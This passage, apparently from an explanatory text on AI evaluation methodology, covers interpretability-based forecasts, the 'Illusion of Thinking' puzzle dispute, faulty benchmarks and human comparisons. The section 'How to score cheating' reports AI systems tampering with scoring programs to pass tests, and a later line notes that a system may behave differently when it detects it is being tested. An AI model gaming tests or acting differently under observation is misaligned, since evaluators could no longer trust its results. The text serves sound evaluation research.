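Finally, the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced set, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. But if the model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers include 50 wrong ones. The method flags 40 of these and 190 right answers, so only about 17% of the flagged answers are wrong.

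### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Huang and colleagues needed the new prompt before they could forecast a model's behaviour on it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined models only on familiar inputs, then forecast how the models would treat a kind of input they had never seen.

They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. The task was underspecified: two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that also satisfied both rules or neither.

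To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. One such string, `())(`, has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. But the third bracket has no opening bracket to match, so the nesting rule rejects it.

| String | Type | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
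| `(())` | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((()` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `))()` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `())(` | New | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `))((` | New | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Sixty-six of the models accepted every new string, as the counting rule would, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28 models rejected at least 90% of the strings, which is close to what the nesting rule would do, and all of these had two or three layers. Only three models rejected every string.

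The last column of the table shows a rule that the researchers had not expected. Eighteen models accepted nearly all new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected nearly all the others. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts about half of those that should be rejected and would have scored only about 75%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training. The models later learned a better rule for familiar strings but went back to the old one when the strings were unfamiliar. In support of this, many one-layer models that ended up counting brackets seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training, and the rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer useful in training. But the researchers did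 not isolate the leftover mechanism itself, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would use. When a model reaches the end of a string, each head divides its attention among the earlier brackets. They looked for heads that separated two kinds of position: those where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far, and all others. Every position in the familiar string `))()` is of the first kind, but a string such as `())))(` contains both kinds, so it can show whether a head separates them.

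In `())))(`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the third position onwards. Li and colleagues counted a head as hierarchical if it gave all such positions more attention than the others, or all of them less, in at least 80% of the strings with both kinds of position. A model can pass the familiar test by counting alone, so a head that tracks order is a hint that the model has learned more than counting.

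A hierarchical head was a good sign that a model would reject most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did so. However, about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head.

The researchers also tested the forecast on models they had set aside. They compared it with two others, one based on a few general attention statistics and one based only on the training settings (depth, width and weight decay).

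| Basis of the forecast | AUC-ROC, familiar training settings | AUC-ROC, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models had the same settings as models already tested, an evaluator could predict better by looking up the settings than by examining the models' internals. Examining attention was more useful when the settings were new, though the forecasts were also less accurate in that case.

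### Removing the patterns

To test whether the models used these heads to apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions, which removes any attention pattern.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always paid more attention to positions where the closing brackets were ahead. In models with these heads, removing the attention patterns made the models follow the nesting rule less often, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Other heads, called sign-matching, switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but removing the patterns made them follow it more often, so the sign-matching pattern predicted use of the rule even though it interfered with it.

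For that comparison, the researchers classified the heads by what they did on the new strings. When they instead classified them by what they did on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would see, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings behaved differently on new ones. The evidence that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it is therefore weaker for the patterns used to make the forecasts.

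Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data. Another possible reason is that every familiar string can be classified by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and equal attention is enough for that. An ablation that does no harm on familiar data may still remove something the model needs on new data.

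In a second experiment, the researchers studied 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. For example, "The cat does see the birds that do sing" becomes "Does the cat see the birds that do sing?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb ("does" or "do") to the front, or to move the one that belongs to the main clause. Both rules produce this question, but they give different results for "The cat that doesn't sleep does play". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the cat that sleep does play?", while moving the main one gives the correct "Does the cat that doesn't sleep play?"

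Models' attention to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted whether they would apply the correct rule to new ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Fifty-nine models had an attention head with this pattern. Removing that head changed their results on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 still got every familiar sentence right. The pattern again helped predict behaviour, but the models could apply the rule without it.

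### Does the model have to use the pattern?

These results seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour, but Li and colleagues found patterns that predicted a model's behaviour even though removing them had no effect on that behaviour or even strengthened it.

Part of the explanation is that the studies had different aims. Huang and colleagues compared answers from one model to identify which were right, while Li and colleagues compared many models to identify which had learned a certain rule. A by-product of learning a rule can show which models learned it, even if the by-product has no effect on their answers. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. That link is useful for prediction even if hair colour itself has no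 effect on pain.

But a by-product is only useful if the evaluator has other models to compare. Li and colleagues had hundreds of small models and could measure their behaviour on new inputs. An evaluator with one large commercial model has no such collection, and a sign that worked for differently trained models may not apply to that model. The lower scores for new training settings show this is a problem even among very similar networks.

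Huang and colleagues' results don't fully support their stronger claim either. On the reworded name-tracking prompts, a linear probe on activations outside the known mechanism scored 0.749, while one on the mechanism's own activations scored 0.665. On most of the other changes, linear probes did better with the mechanism's activations. This is good evidence that the features a model uses are usually more reliable than other features, but not that they always are.

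Li and colleagues describe their finding as proof that such a separation can occur, not that it generally does. An evaluator needs to know how the model performs the task internally to forecast from a mechanism, but needs a record of similar models to forecast from a by-product.

### Building a failure from a mechanism

Researchers who know a model's mechanism can also use it to construct an input on which the model should fail. For example, if they knew that the rule-of-thumb adder looks only three columns ahead, they could write down 12,345 + 27,655 without searching for it.

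Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did something similar with a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). They studied how it counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to end the line. From its attention patterns, they identified a way the counting could go wrong. They then wrote text, which they called a visual illusion, containing characters that disrupt the count.

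This is strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers specified the failure in advance, and a vague or mistaken account of the mechanism probably wouldn't have led them to it. But one successful illusion doesn't show that they could have predicted the model's other errors.

### Forecasts for olympiad problems

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge is designed to test such forecasts on much harder tasks and stronger models. For each item, entrants are given a mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model is robust to that change. Štefánik and colleagues label the model non-robust if it fails on most of the changed versions, and robust otherwise. A model labelled robust could therefore still fail on four versions out of ten, but the organisers plan to leave out borderline cases.

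They expect to have at least eight models. With 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, this would give about 1,200 items for training and 240 for testing. If the 240 items were independent, a score of 69% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The real margin will probably be larger, because the items share the same 30 problems and few models.

The organisers tried two simple methods on a sample of the data, using one model with eight billion parameters. A linear probe on the activations at the last word of the problem reached 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. The stated uncertainties are 7.5 and 10.1 points, so the linear probe may be little better than guessing, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance. Each figure is also the best result among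 several types of classifier, so both are probably slightly too high.

The organisers' choice of models could give the entrants' methods a shortcut. On the competition's website, Štefánik and colleagues describe a simpler version of the task with one robust model and one that relies on misleading patterns. A method could do well by recognising which model it had been given, without learning anything about how the model solved the problem. Labels for each combination of problem, model and change make this harder, because the same model can be robust on one problem and not on another. The organisers also plan to report results separately for each model, which would help to reveal any such shortcut.

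The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026. A high winning score wouldn't necessarily show that examining a model's internals helps, because the rules also let entrants use word probabilities and other statistics of the model's output. To test whether it does, the organisers would have to compare the best method that uses activations with the best one that doesn't, on the same test items.

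## Deciding whether a result belongs to the system or to the test

A surprising result can come from the test rather than the system. The program that graded the olympiad triangle problem, for instance, would have marked some correct answers wrong. An evaluator has to check the questions, scoring and test conditions for faults before treating a failure as a lack of ability or a pass as proof of ability.

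### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives an example from research on babies. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, so Jean Piaget argued that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements.

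Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argued that researchers should distinguish performance from competence when they compare people with AI systems. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives an extreme example of a mismatch between test and subject. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test that works well for people, partly because dogs can't read.

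A test score can understate or overstate a system's ability. Mitchell's group tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC-AGI puzzles. When the puzzles were images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, for instance because they misjudged its size. When the puzzles were grids of numbers, the models sometimes produced the right grid for the wrong reason, and they stated the intended rule for only about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people. Although a model's account of its own method can be false, the stated rules here almost always matched the grids the models produced.

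The distinction can also become an excuse, because an evaluator can always find some obstacle to blame for a failure. Before claiming that a system has a hidden competence, an evaluator should name the obstacle, remove it and test again.

### Checks before interpreting a result

After a failure, the evaluator should:

- confirm that the question has a solution and that the recorded answer is correct
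- read the system's answer, in case it refused, ran out of space or used a format that the scorer rejects
- check that the system understood the instructions
- repeat the test without the suspected obstacle, for example with a longer output limit or a different harness.

After a pass, the evaluator should:

- give the scorer some deliberately wrong answers and confirm that it rejects them
- look for contamination
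- think of ways to get the answer without the ability, and run a control that blocks them
- repeat the run, in case the success was luck.

Mitchell illustrates a good control with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if it couldn't see the questioner's face. It had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping.

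### The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a long dispute about how to interpret a model's failure. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
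|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
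| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, using a simulator to check every move, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a single wrong move. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer, but they began to reason less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their output limits. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems.

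### Output limits

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models often had no room to write out the answer. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. At about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, the list would take about 328,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. The largest puzzle whose answer would fit has 12 discs and needs about 41,000 tokens.

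This objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 discs from a revised version of the paper. But it can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short; one reportedly wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. That may explain some failures, but in the eight-disc puzzles the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50, and stopping a correct list early doesn't introduce a wrong move.

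Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. They ran ten trials at each size, and the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. The length of a single reply was therefore not the main obstacle for this model, although errors could still add up across replies.

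Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state a correct general method, but not that they could carry it out. They may also have recalled the method rather than devised it, since the program is a standard textbook example.

### Unsolvable puzzles

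Lawsen's other main objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs can't cross safely, so even a model that correctly answered that there was no solution would have scored zero. The objection is correct for these puzzles, and the revised paper limits River Crossing to fewer than six pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable. That failure was real, but it may not have been general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with solvable puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. Some failures may also have come from misunderstanding the rules. In a published example with only two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly identified a violation of the safety rule.

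Gemini also reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but this only requires repeating a simple pattern. If two pairs cross and one pair returns each time, nobody is ever separated from their own agent, and everyone is across after 197 trips. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a much smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

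### Small errors over many moves

As with longer word problems, occasional errors add up even if a system has learned the right method. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make all 1,023 moves of a ten-disc puzzle correctly only about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models' accuracy per step isn't constant over long tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a model's attention build up over a task and cause a wrong answer once they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the task's length c, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can go. If q is 2, it simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

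The table compares this formula with a constant error rate. It uses an r of about 0.0000021, which makes the two agree at ten discs.

| Discs | Moves | Success with a constant 0.1% error rate | Success if errors build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 11% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 3% |

Both columns fall steeply because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a general method. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp falls on nine kinds of puzzle, in tests that included newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They take abrupt falls as a sign of rules of thumb and expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. They overlook that a reliable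 algorithm with rare slips would produce the same abrupt fall.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the discs at random, so that a memorised list of moves would not work, and told the models how to choose each disc. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, roughly as the formula predicts. This result supports the view that the models failed at carrying out the method rather than at finding it. The result is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because other processes could produce a similar curve.

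Shojaee and colleagues offer two replies to such explanations. For one, they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight discs. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can still compute a move wrongly without it.

In the other experiment, the models received an algorithm for the puzzle, and their performance didn't improve. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm spelled out how to solve the puzzle, so the result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. For Checker Jumping, however, the algorithm was a trial-and-error search that backs up whenever it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have had to find the solution.

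The paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves right with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12, which is harder to explain by slips alone. The first 1,023 moves of the standard 12-disc solution are the same as the 10-disc solution, so the early moves were no harder. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the model may also have applied its method less consistently to the larger puzzle.

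The objections refute the claims about unsolvable puzzles and about answers too long to print. The remaining results are good evidence that these models could not reliably write out hundreds of dependent moves without tools, which matters for a claim about long, unaided work. They don't establish that the models lacked a general method. In *LEAD* (2026), the model writes both its chosen move and the resulting position, which could help to locate the fault. A correct move followed by a wrong position would suggest that the model had lost track of the puzzle rather than chosen badly.

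### Faulty questions and faulty scoring

Widely used benchmarks also contain faulty items. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Not every error makes the recorded answer wrong. But if one recorded answer in ten were wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would score about 90%. A system that scored 95% would have to match some of the wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen them in training.

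In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and test programs check the repairs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate for the whole benchmark could be higher than 16% but is probably well below 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. For the same reason, the audit provides little evidence about how often tests accept bad repairs.

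The checking procedure that Utsho and colleagues print for Checker Jumping can accept illegal moves. The rules allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour, but the procedure confirms only that the square in between is occupied. A move in which a red checker jumps over another red one could therefore pass.

Scoring rules also differ in what they count as success. Shojaee and colleagues' simulator accepts any legal solution, however long. *Think Fast* (2026) includes a related puzzle, the Tower of London, and accepts only solutions with the fewest possible moves. A system that usually takes one move too many could score 100% under the first rule and near zero under the second.

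### How to score cheating

Sometimes a system passes a test by cheating, for example by tampering with the scoring program. The evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. Suppose that in ten attempts a system succeeds legitimately four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if they count as successes.

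This choice had a large effect on a measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours for the same behaviour, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR had said in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures would be doubtful even if everyone agreed on the scoring.

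None of the three rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because it might have solved the task legitimately. Leaving the attempts out can leave a set of tasks that is easier on average, if the model cheats mostly on hard ones. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun those tasks. Until then, the evaluator should report all the figures and say which rule produced each one.

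### Comparisons with people

A "human score" can be the median person's score, the best person's score or a group's pooled score, which counts a question as solved if anyone in the group gets it right. Suppose five people take a test of 100 questions, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting any question right. The median score will be about 60%, the best score will be about 66% on average, and the pooled score will be about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). A system that scores 80% is better than every person in the group but worse than the pooled result. If the evaluator uses the pooled score, the system should also get five attempts at each question.

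Real people tend to miss the same difficult questions, so pooling usually helps less than this. Pooling still explains how designers can call a test fully solvable by people even though most people fail parts of it, as with ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of people to compare the system with matters as much as the statistic. Members of the public are a reasonable comparison for a game without instructions but not for research mathematics. The evaluator should also report how much practice people had, what instructions they received and whether they earned more for doing well. Unpaid volunteers may give up on a puzzle they could have solved, while a model keeps going.

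Some human figures are estimated rather than measured. *Think Fast* estimates that people need between 1.2 and 46.2 seconds to solve its Tower of London puzzles. It calculates these times from published research, for instance by adding 2.5 seconds for each counter-intuitive move. Such estimates may be good enough to rank puzzles by difficulty, but they are weaker evidence that a model is faster than a person.

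In the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute, a fair human comparison would put people under the models' constraints. They would have to write out hundreds of moves without pegs or discs to look at, and a single mistake would count as failure. Many people who can solve the puzzle with real discs would probably fail. Their failure would weaken the inference that a model lacks understanding because it fails the same test, though it wouldn't make the models more reliable.

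### Mitchell's four tests

Mitchell's complaint is that most studies report only accuracy on one benchmark. She wants them to test four other things as well:

- consistency: whether a system gives the same answer when the evaluator repeats the question
- robustness: whether it copes with changes that wouldn't affect people's answers
- generalisation: whether it also does well on other benchmarks for the same ability
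- mechanism: how it gets its answers.

She and Martha Lewis tested the robustness of a 2023 finding that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one, the task was to change pqrs in the same way that abc changes to abd. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and stated the new order in the question. People did about as well as before, so the questions were no harder, but the GPT models did much worse.

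She also wants researchers to repeat each other's experiments and look for other explanations, as psychologists do. A 2007 study reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another climb a hill over one that pushes it down. Other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had been helped, and found that babies' choices followed the bouncing. After more argument, a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The exchange over Apple's puzzles was shorter, but it led to corrected tests and a narrower conclusion.

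These checks can't settle every case, because a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

### Reading results from all three kinds of test

The next table lists some common patterns of results. At least two explanations fit each pattern, and the last column gives a test that could tell the explanations apart.

| OOD tests | Adversarial search | Inside the model | Rival explanations | Next test |
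|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Finds no failures | A general mechanism | The ability is general, or both the search and the study of the mechanism covered too few inputs | Run the same search on a system with a known fault, and check the mechanism on larger or stranger inputs |
| Pass | Finds no failures | Many rules of thumb | The rules together cover the whole task family, or the test items resemble the training data | Write new items that fall between the rules or bring them into conflict |
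| Pass | Finds failures | A shortcut | The shortcut also works on the OOD items, or the model uses another method on those items | Build items on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, and change the activations that carry it |
| Pass | Finds failures | Nothing clear | The system has a narrow fault, or the search made the questions ambiguous or found chance errors | Have people answer the failed items, then test fresh items of the same type |
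| Fail | Finds failures easily | A general mechanism | The system has the method but slips or runs out of space, or the researchers' search created the match | Shorten the answers or raise the limit, and look for the same mechanism in an untrained network |
| Fail | Does no better than random changes | A shortcut | The system has not learned the general rule, or the new items are faulty or unclear | Check the answers, add a comprehension test and compare with people on the same items |
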